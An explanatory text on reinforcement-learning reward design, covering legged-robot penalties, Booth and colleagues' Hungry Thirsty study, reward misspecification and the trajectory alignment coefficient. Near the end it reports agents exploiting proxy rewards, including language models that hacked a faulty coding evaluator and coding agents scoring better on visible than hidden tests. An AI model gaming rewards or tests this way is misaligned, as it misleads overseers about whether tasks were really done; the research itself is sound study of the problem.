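Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal. They explain that low penalties on joint torque and speed lead to unnatural movement, while high penalties lead to a robot that stands still. Standing still is a local optimum because a robot that can't yet walk is penalised for every movement without getting anywhere. Small changes to its behaviour therefore lower its reward, even though a very different behaviour would raise it.

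Their remedy was to phase in the penalties. The code multiplies every penalty by a factor that starts at 0.3, while the task terms keep their full weight. After each round of training, it raises the factor to the power 0.997, which brings it to 0.61 after 300 rounds and 0.94 after 1,000. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to walk and to handle objects, starts its penalties at zero and increases them as the tasks get harder. Knox and colleagues recommended the same approach for crash penalties in driving. Phasing in penalties helps only if walking is the best policy under the final weights. If standing still is better under those weights, the robot may learn to walk and then gradually stop.

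Designers still have to deal with this problem. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that on stepping stones and balance beams, a robot trained from scratch tends to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, so its designers added a velocity bonus to get it across. The reward in *Agile But Safe* (2024) includes a penalty for waiting, weighted twice as heavily as the reward for speed. Robots can also get stuck on a movement that fails. In some runs in *Learning and Adapting Agile Locomotion Skills by Transferring Experience* (2023), a robot learning to jump a hurdle tried to somersault over it, which never worked, and it couldn't learn anything else.

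Discounting can make a robot wait even after it has learned to walk. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues gave ANYmal six seconds to reach a target and rewarded its position only during the last second. Penalties for torque and similar quantities applied throughout. The robot stood still until the last moment and then sprinted, because later penalties count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps per second, delaying a penalty by three seconds cuts its weight to 22%.

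The team added a penalty for moving slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target. In theory, a robot could avoid this penalty by pacing in a circle at 0.11 m/s, but pacing incurs a torque penalty, so it scores lower than standing still did before the change.

Penalties can make falling over worthwhile, because a fall usually ends the run and prevents further penalties. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained animated characters, ends the run after a fall and gives the character zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling if the character would otherwise have earned a positive reward, but encourages it if the total reward per step would have been negative.

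Hwangbo and colleagues penalize a fall by 1. At their discount factor of 0.9988, a robot that would otherwise incur a net penalty of more than 0.0012 per step forever does better to fall immediately. They kept the fall penalty at 1 and tuned the other terms around it. Another common safeguard is to replace any negative total reward with zero. This removes the incentive to fall, but once the total is zero, worse behavior adds no further penalty.

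### One walking reward, term by term

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) gives the nine-term reward used to train ANYmal to follow speed and direction commands over slopes, stairs and rubble. The code multiplies each weight by the length of a time step, so the examples below are amounts per second.

| Term | What the code measures | Weight | Example |
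|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Match between actual and commanded velocity | 1 | 1 for a perfect match |
| Turning | Match between actual and commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 for a perfect match |
| Bouncing | Vertical velocity, squared | 4 | −0.04 at 0.1 m/s |
| Rocking | Roll and pitch rates, squared | 0.05 | −0.01 at 0.5 radians per second |
| Torque | Torque squared, summed over the joints | 0.00002 | −0.12 if each of 12 joints applies 22 newton-metres |
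| Joint motion | Joint speeds and accelerations, squared | 0.001 | Discussed below |
| Jerky actions | Rate of change of the target joint positions, squared | 0.25 | Discussed below |
| Collisions | Number of contacts by knees, shanks or the side of a foot | 0.001 | −0.001 for one lasting contact |
| Foot air time | Seconds each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 | 2 | Discussed below |

The first two terms express the task. They use the formula

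$$\phi(\text{error}) = e^{-\text{error}^2/0.25}$$

which gives 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.5 m/s has an error of 0.5, so it still earns 0.37 of the speed reward, plus the full reward for not turning.

Any advantage walking has over standing must therefore come from the remaining 0.63. Suppose walking involves the bouncing and rocking shown in the table and a total squared torque of 6,000, while standing requires a total of 2,000. If we ignore the other terms, the rewards per second are as follows.

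| Torque weight | Walking | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 (published) | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.0001 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Standing still earns more total reward than walking once the torque weight reaches about seven times the published value. If the commanded speed is 0.25 m/s, standing earns 0.78 of the speed reward, so with the same torques it earns more than walking at about twice the published weight. An engineer who raises the torque penalty to keep the motors cool could therefore get a robot that walks briskly when commanded to but stands still when the commanded speed is low.

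The air-time term encourages longer steps, which Rudin and colleagues (2021) consider more visually appealing. The published formula doesn't specify when the robot receives this reward. If the robot received it at every time step, it could earn more and more by holding one foot in the air, so presumably it receives the reward when a foot lands.

On that reading, a gait in which each foot spends 0.3 seconds in the air and 0.3 on the ground loses about 0.05 per second. If both times double to 0.6, the gait gains about 0.01. Suppose the longer steps also incur an extra 0.1 per second in penalties for torque and bouncing. At the published weight of 2, the air-time term favors long steps by only 0.07, so short steps earn more reward overall. Doubling the weight raises that advantage to 0.13, which is enough for long steps to earn more.

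The weights for joint motion and jerky actions look too large if the units are radians and seconds. If a joint swings 0.3 radians to each side twice a second, its average squared acceleration is about 1,100. For twelve such joints, the penalty would be about 13 per second, while perfect tracking earns 1.5, so the robot would score higher by standing still. Since it did walk, the code probably used other units or smaller weights. The size of the penalty for jerky actions is also unclear, because measuring the change per time step instead of per second makes it 2,500 times smaller. Someone who copied the table into new code might get a robot that never moves.

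The collision penalty, by contrast, is so small that a knee could rest against a step for 1,000 seconds before the penalty cancelled the reward for one second of perfect speed tracking. Contact with the robot's main body ends the run, which is probably a much stronger deterrent. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) sets different contact penalties within the reward, 8 for the body, head, hip or thigh and only 0.2 for the calf.

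Rudin and colleagues (2021) say that their robots always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held their bodies too high or too low until the team tuned the reward weights. Very different gaits can also earn almost the same reward. In the competition described in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), agents moved a simulated human skeleton with one artificial leg at a commanded velocity. One team trained a policy that turned around and walked backwards, and a second policy that hopped on the healthy leg. The policies scored 9,954.5 and 9,949.0, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the hopping policy.

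The winning team found that agents trained directly to walk slowly moved sideways like crabs or dragged a leg. These gaits earned nearly the same reward as a natural one but were less stable, and the skeleton tended to fall when the commanded velocity changed. The team got a natural gait by first training the agent to run as fast as possible and then lowering the target speed in stages, so the gait depended on earlier training as well as the reward. They did not fully understand why running first helped.

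### What the real machine adds

Training a robot directly on hardware is slow, and *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) warns that extensive trial and error can damage legged robots. Engineers therefore usually train in simulation, run the policy on the real robot, and return to the simulator when something goes wrong. This adds a second cycle of revision to the one described in the audits of driving rewards, and the reward changes as a result.

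A simulated robot can stamp its feet without damaging anything, but on a real robot hard landings are loud and can damage the motors and structure, so Rudin and colleagues (2022) added a penalty on foot acceleration. Their torque penalty also has a physical meaning, since the heat lost in the motors is proportional to the squared torque. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises dragging the feet, grazing the edges of stairs with the legs, and sudden changes in the forces on the feet, which cause backlash in the motors.

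Other terms protect against errors in the simulator. Motor power is torque times joint speed, and it is negative when a motor acts as a brake, so a penalty on power becomes a reward during braking. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* penalizes the absolute value of power so that the policy can't earn reward by exploiting inaccuracies in simulated contact. The formula printed in *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending*, published four years later, omits the absolute value. The omission may be harmless in an accurate simulator, but some simulators have errors that a policy can exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking.

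When Rudin and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated robot's position for too short a time at the end of a run, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The run ended before the robot could crash, as a real one would have. Rewarding position for a full second forced the robot to come to a stable stop.

When a policy works in simulation and fails on the robot, the reward may not be the cause. Hwangbo and colleagues trained three policies by the same procedure and changed only the simulated motors. One policy was trained with idealised motors and another with a detailed engineering model that the team had spent more than a week tuning. Both made the real robot's limbs shake violently, and it fell before completing a step, probably because neither motor model captured delays properly.

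For the third policy, they trained a small neural network to predict the motors' torque, using less than four minutes of recordings from the real robot. On test recordings of walking, the network's typical error was about 1 newton-metre, against 5.7 for the idealised motor model. The policy walked for five minutes under random commands and pushes without falling, and another policy trained the same way broke the robot's speed record by 25%. An engineer who saw only the shaking might have raised the penalty on jerky actions and made the robot more sluggish without fixing the delays.

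Safety was harder to specify than the task itself. The walking rewards took about two days to design, while a reward for getting up after a fall took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was easy, but the team had to revise the reward several times to prevent hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts. The policy worked on the real robot on the first attempt. The team then loosened the limits on joint speed, which raised the success rate to 100%.

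### Where the design work has moved

Fast simulation makes each revision faster to test. Rudin and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics processor and trained a policy for rough terrain in under 20 minutes. Comparable earlier systems had needed 12 to 120 hours. At that speed, a team can try about 70 versions of a reward in a day, although someone still has to watch the results and decide what to change. Their nine reward terms worked unchanged on an older ANYmal and on one carrying an arm. A smaller robot needed lower torque penalties, and the two-legged robot Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot.

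Fast simulation also makes sparser rewards practical. Rudin and colleagues (2022) rewarded a robot only at the end of each run, which left it free to choose its own route, speed and gait. They compared this reward with one for tracking a commanded velocity and one given at every step for being near the target. The table gives the hardest terrain that the policy trained with each reward crossed at least 95% of the time.

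| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Position, at every step | Position, last second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of each step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

A robot has to speed up and slow down to jump a gap, which a reward for constant velocity discourages. The sparse reward let the robot vary its speed but made training less stable, and changing the random seed could ruin a run. The team doubled the number of steps collected before each update and added a temporary reward for moving in the right direction. That reward ignores speed, so a robot could in principle collect extra reward by moving slowly towards the target and quickly back. The code removes the temporary reward once the robot earns half the maximum task reward, which leaves little time to exploit it.

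Some teams have used fewer reward terms and put more knowledge into the rest of the system. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) uses a reward with only two terms, forward speed and a penalty for turning, and builds assumptions about walking into the structure of the neural network. Even this reward gives half the maximum for standing still, and the maximum for any speed between the target and twice the target. *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2023) gives no reward for a jump until the run ends, partly because its designers feared that a dense reward would cause unwanted behaviour. This required a search method that can handle sparse rewards.

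*WARL* (2026) helps the robot during training with artificial forces instead of a richer reward. The forces push and turn the robot's body, and they fade as it improves. Two different robots learned six tasks this way, with only the standing height adjusted for each robot. Performance dropped temporarily each time the forces weakened, and the robots did not discover some movements that use footholds, probably because the forces had dominated their exploration. The designer has fewer reward weights to tune but has to decide which forces to apply and when to remove them.

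Motion imitation replaces many of the reward terms for style. The designer supplies a recorded or animated movement, and the reward measures how closely the robot matches it. *DeepMimic* did this for animated characters, and engineers have since done it for real humanoid robots. A clip of a person walking specifies posture, rhythm and foot clearance without a separate weight for each. But someone has to find suitable clips, adapt them to a robot with different proportions, and decide how much the robot may deviate. Imitation also rewards how the robot moves rather than what it achieves, so a recorded stride could fail on terrain that wasn't in the recording, much as the racing drone's planned trajectory failed when the physics changed.

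With a hard constraint, the engineer sets a limit on average torque and maximises the reward within it, rather than choosing how heavily to penalise a unit of torque relative to the reward for a unit of speed. A standard method still penalises torque, but adjusts the weight of the penalty automatically, raising it while the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The advantage is that limits have physical units, and an engineer can often find them on a motor's data sheet.

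*GeCCo* uses two such devices. It ends a run if the robot's body touches something or if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds, which also discourages standing still. Later in training, it adds a penalty when a foot moves faster than 1.75 m/s while the robot is walking, or 0.5 m/s while it is handling an object. Its main reward is for making the specified contacts with the ground or an object, so it favours no particular gait, but another part of the system has to choose the contacts.

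Limits need tuning too, as Hwangbo and colleagues found when they loosened the limits on joint speed. If a robot early in training cannot move without breaking a limit, an automatically adjusted penalty will keep rising until the robot stands still. Researchers also still use long lists of weighted penalties. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* has seven terms for the joints alone.

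Designing a reward for a grasping task often means dividing the task into stages and measuring each one. Popov and colleagues found that they could avoid this by starting some runs partway through the task. They used an already trained controller to bring the arm to a random point along a successful attempt, and the learner continued from there. Then a reward for a finished stack was enough. The arm learned the task within 1 million steps, while learning it from scratch with the staged reward took up to 10 million. But the method requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

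Another option is to train a model to estimate progress from camera images and to reward increases in the estimate, so that the designer no longer has to measure the position of every brick. One example is the potential that Müller and Kudenko learned from an AI model's judgements of images. Such a model can make the same error as the human judges who mistook a hand in front of an object for a grasp. Using the estimate as a potential limits the harm from such errors only if the designer also has a separate, reliable check that the robot has finished the task.

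## Controlled experiments on reward design

The Sophy and ANYmal teams often changed the reward, the simulator and the network together, so their reports seldom show the effect of the reward alone. In a small simulated world, researchers can hold everything else fixed, count success exactly and train thousands of agents. Booth and colleagues used such a world to study trial-and-error reward design. They first tested thousands of rewards by computer, then watched 30 people write their own.

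### The same reward under different settings

The test world, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking ends thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The best plan is to eat until thirst returns, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

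The designer chooses four numbers, and the agent receives one of them at each step, depending on its condition:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

Written this way, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer who wants to encourage drinking might raise the second number, which is a form of shaping.

Booth and colleagues gave each number in the reward one of nine values from −1 to 1 and discarded combinations that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. For each reward, they trained ten agents by Q-learning and counted the steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes. Then they changed one setting, trained new agents and compared the new ranking of the rewards with the original using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

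| Setting changed | First value | Second value | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ties aside, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on which reward is better in 53.5% of pairs of rewards. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Among four algorithms compared on 107 rewards written by the human participants, PPO and A2C had the highest correlation, at 0.25. The other five pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13.

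Booth and colleagues call a reward **overfitted** to a learning setup (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if some other reward does worse in that setup but better across the wider range of setups. The term comes from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data closely but still fail on new data.

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] produced an extreme gap between two algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger, out of a possible million, while agents trained with A2C averaged 107. These figures were partly due to luck, since the researchers picked this reward because the gap was so large. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the gap shrank to about 139,000 against 15,000, which is still very large.

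Luck of this kind also lowers the correlations in the table. With ten agents per reward, even two rankings made under identical settings would disagree somewhat, and Booth and colleagues don't report by how much. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a more recent comparison in which results varied more between training runs than the measured difference between the rewards. It recommends counting each training run, not each test example, as one observation.

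Some of the disagreement arises because the discount factor is part of the objective. Under [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5], an agent loses 0.1 per step when it is only hungry and 0.05 when it is also thirsty. Suppose the food is five steps from the water. At γ = 0.5, an agent that never drinks has a return of −0.10. An agent that drinks and walks to the food loses 0.19 on the walk, and even the highest possible reward at every later step adds only 0.06, so the best policy is to stay thirsty. At γ = 0.99, the reward from eating easily outweighs the loss on the walk. Over 1,000 training runs at each setting, agents averaged about 99,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.5. The discount factor similarly affected early braking in the racing example.

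The reward that ranked first at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], is a rescaled version of the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. In the retests it did about as well as the reward that had ranked first at γ = 0.5 and clearly better than the one that had ranked first at γ = 0.8. The task metric itself came first for both PPO and A2C, but the rescaled version lost by a wide margin when the learning rate rose to 0.25. In this world, at least, the plainest statement of the task was a good choice under many settings, though not all.

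Rankings of learning algorithms also change with the settings, the environment and the length of training, according to evidence reviewed in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025). Booth and colleagues suggest that researchers define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable setting of the algorithm. A team can then tune the second reward for each algorithm and still compare all the algorithms on the first.

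### What 30 practitioners submitted

The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and 7 advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. All had research experience or a course in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could train agents, watch them and try again. The ten whose final choices produced the best agents would earn an extra $10.

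Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1] without shaping, but 97% of the participants used shaping. They tried about four rewards on average. For every final reward, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy and checked whether it did as well on the task as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that did not specify the task in every layout.

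The finding on overfitting depends more on how one counts. Booth and colleagues considered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. For 15 of them, an earlier reward produced at least 20,000 more steps without hunger than the submitted one under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, for [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

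This test is fairly loose because a margin of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is only 4 steps per 200-step episode, and every combination of an earlier reward and an algorithm gave participants another chance to fail. When the researchers instead averaged each reward's results over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had overfitted.

### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Most of the invalid rewards arose because participants set the reward for each condition according to how good they judged that condition to be, which 83% of participants did. Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1.0), that being both was worst (−1.0), and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so being only hungry received 0.3 and being only thirsty received −0.35.

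These numbers seem sensible as a description of how pleasant each condition is, but the learning algorithm adds them up over time. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the grid P25 used, and the agent has just had a drink and won't get thirsty again before it reaches the food. The table follows one round trip.

| Stage | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
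| Walk to the food, hungry only | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns (average) | 10 | 1, then −0.35 at the last step | 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | | **2.65** |
| **Drink for 29 steps instead** | **29** | **0.3** | **8.7** |

Even if thirst returned on a tenth of the steps at the water, drinking would still earn about 4.9. The assumption also makes the trip to the food look better than it is, since the agent gets there without becoming thirsty only 39% of the time. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat, which scores zero on the task metric.

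The problem with P25's reward was the sizes of the numbers, not the order in which they ranked the four conditions. The reward [0, 0.02, 0.01, 1] keeps that order, but with it the round trip earns 9.21 and drinking for 29 steps earns 0.58. The sizes matter because the agent spends different amounts of time in each condition, so the designer has to consider how long a policy can stay in each one.

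Only 30% of participants mentioned anything of this sort. One, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. P23 nevertheless submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives that state a reward of 0.5. When the food is three steps away, a successful 17-step round trip earns 11.35 and drinking for the same 17 steps earns 8.5, so the agent eats. When the food is nine steps away, the round trip takes 29 steps and earns 14.05, while drinking for that long earns 14.5, so the agent stays at the water. P23 would have seen no sign of the error after training an agent in the easy layout.

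Most of the driving rewards gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked, for the same reason. The driving audit couldn't show how the designers had reasoned, but Booth and colleagues recorded participants thinking aloud, so their study is better evidence of the cause.

The evidence comes from one toy task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students. An engineer with months to spare might notice an agent that never eats. But Hungry Thirsty has only four numbers to set and an exact measure of success, and few robot tasks have either. The 53% may not hold in professional robotics, but the experiment shows that people who know the definition of return can forget to use it.

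### When non-experts write goals and rewards

Trained people make this mistake, so others might do better by stating the goal plainly. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with fifteen people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. They watched videos of simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase. They then specified each behaviour as a goal, by choosing facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by filling in a table of scores for combinations of facts and actions.

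Errors appeared in 82% of the goals but only 53% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase. The robot puts the suitcase down at the end, so no plan could satisfy every condition in the goal. A reward can still work if it gives points for holding the suitcase.

This advantage disappeared in two follow-up studies. When the videos pointed out which facts had stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. When another 15 assigned scores only to facts, not actions, both figures were 67%. So the first result probably came more from participants misunderstanding the word "goal" in that interface than from any natural talent for specifying rewards.

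People still preferred goals to rewards. In the main study, participants took an average of 149 seconds to specify a reward and 82 seconds to specify a goal, and 87% found goals easier. When a different group had to pick which of three videos matched a given specification, they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

Rani and colleagues counted a reward as correct if no behaviour scored higher under it than the one in the video. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore correct, since it makes every behaviour equally good. About 9% of the rewards counted as correct despite such ties. The tasks also ruled out loops, so a participant who thought like P25 could not have produced an agent that drinks forever. The study shows that beginners can write workable rewards for short tasks with a definite end, but not whether they can do so for tasks without one.

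### Faulty rewards and stronger agents

P23's reward looked fine in an easy layout and failed in a hard one. A reward that looks fine with a weak agent can also fail with a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) were the first to study this effect systematically, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately imperfect rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy and measured the result with a separate true reward. To vary the agents' ability, they mainly changed the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

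| Task | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true reward depends on average journey time, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the cars on the ramp and leave them there.

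A hypothetical example shows how keeping a car from merging can raise a proxy reward based on average speed. If 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average is 28.5. If the waiting car merges and all 20 cars slow to 28, the average is 28. The proxy reward is higher in the first case, even though the waiting car never reaches its destination.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a **phase transition**. This worries them because an engineer who tests a series of slightly larger networks sees the proxy and the true reward improve together and has no warning that the true reward will drop. An ordinary check of the proxy does not help much either, because in most of the tasks, runs with a higher proxy reward also tended to have a higher true reward, even for policies that exploited the proxy.

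Two of the five declines are less clearly failures. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because, unlike the proxy, it penalized the political harm of restrictions imposed without visible illness. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, which cost more than it saved at $0.32 a unit and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Many patients would prefer the larger networks' treatment. The traffic cases are more convincing examples of failure because almost nobody would defend making a car wait on the ramp forever.

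The team also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than a good one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and each of the three detectors fell below 60% on at least one task.

Later tests with language models gave mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in a coding environment, where models visibly hacked the reward only once they were large enough to reason, when asked, about the faulty evaluator. But *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. Strong and weak models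 alike passed nearly all the visible tests.

These results are compatible because the highest proxy reward required different behaviour in the two experiments. On the highway, the car has to stop to earn the highest reward, so a better optimiser ends up further from the goal. A coding agent can pass every visible test by writing a good program, which a stronger model is more likely to be able to do. Whether ability helps or hurts may therefore depend on whether doing the task properly also earns the maximum reward.

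### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Checking a reward by watching a trained agent takes a lot of time and compute, and it shows only the behaviors that agent has found so far. Most people still check rewards this way. In the survey that Booth and colleagues ran alongside their study, 18 of 24 practitioners had judged their latest reward by watching the agent after training, and only 2 had scored example runs.

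Scoring example runs needs no training at all. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a single number, the **trajectory alignment coefficient**. A person says which of two runs is better, for many pairs of runs, and a program computes which run in each pair has the higher return. The coefficient is Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of answers:

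$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking matches the reward's, and Q is the number on which the two rankings are opposite. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's judgement. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q).

The earlier driving reward gave 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. It ranked a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a parked one, while most people would rather stay parked. Success, the risky car, the parked car and a certain crash form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches people's on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

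The one wrongly ranked pair makes the reward dangerous, but it counts no more than the others. Changing the crash reward to −91 lowers the risky car's average to −0.1 and raises the coefficient to 1, its maximum. But the reward would still favour driving for a car that crashes on one trip in twenty. A high coefficient is evidence only about the kinds of run in the sample, so Muslimani and colleagues (2025) advise collecting runs that differ widely in behaviour.

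They also proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the runs never end and both runs in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

In a test with 11 practitioners, each person repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty after seeing an expert's ranking of 12 runs. With only the reward formulas, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. They also reported less mental effort. However, the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that decided which reward was better, so the coefficient was based on unusually good information.

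*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which eleven other practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye. All participants could see the returns of example runs under their current weights, but only six saw the coefficient. The table lists each person's final reward and the share of test flights in which a trained agent touched the pad.

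| Coefficient | Touched the pad | Saw the coefficient while tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.24 | 0% | No |

The group that saw the coefficient averaged 63%, and the other group averaged 20%. The difference is statistically significant, but the 20% average comes from one success and four complete failures, so one different participant could have changed it a lot.

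The coefficient also predicts success only roughly. Agents trained on a reward that scored 0.62 always succeeded, while those trained on one that scored 0.61 always failed. The participant with a coefficient of 0.73 and a success rate of 17% had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. That reward agrees well with human judgement, but it is sparse, so the agents probably struggled to learn from it. The coefficient can show that a reward ranks finished runs sensibly, but not that an agent can learn from it.

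### Learning the weights from comparisons

Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the next step was to have a program adjust them. If the reward is a weighted sum, each human comparison of two runs constrains the weights, because the preferred run must have the higher total. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives the reward terms from the outcomes that people care about, then uses these constraints to narrow down the set of acceptable weights.

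Muslimani and colleagues (2026) instead train the reward to maximise the coefficient. A count of agreements jumps from one value to another, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so they replace it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

$$\text{average of } \; y \cdot \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the curve rises.

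Cross-entropy, the usual method for training reward models, fits the preference probabilities that language-model developers also use. It responds more strongly than Soft-TAC when the reward sharply disagrees with a person's judgement. Suppose the reward scores the run that the person rejected 3 points higher. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Under Soft-TAC with α = 1, it is about 0.01. This makes Soft-TAC less sensitive to a person's mistakes, but a correct judgement may also have little effect on training if the reward starts out badly wrong about it.

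The gain was small on simple tasks. In Lunar Lander, the success rate was 70% with Soft-TAC rewards, 50% with cross-entropy rewards and 100% with the simulator's own reward. The difference between the two learned rewards could be due to chance. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on either kind of learned reward scored about 1,000, compared with 2,540 for the simulator's reward. Other researchers also use the coefficient to grade learned rewards. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), one established method scored 0.88 on a running task and 0.47 on a walking task, so a method's success on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

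The clearest difference came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For a time trial at Sarthe, the program learned a single weight, on progress along the track, from 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap was always preferred. Training with cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, because the comparisons that the reward got wrong cancelled out the rest. Training with Soft-TAC gave 7. Agents then drove all 552 cars in the game, and their best laps averaged 270.7 seconds with a weight of 7, 276.0 with the default of 1, and 277.7 with 0.5. An engineer might also have found 7 by trying a few values, since there was only one weight to set, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

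For races against other cars, experts watched videos and ranked drives from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 comparisons. The program learned two weights and kept the rest of the reward fixed.

| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | Near 0 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |
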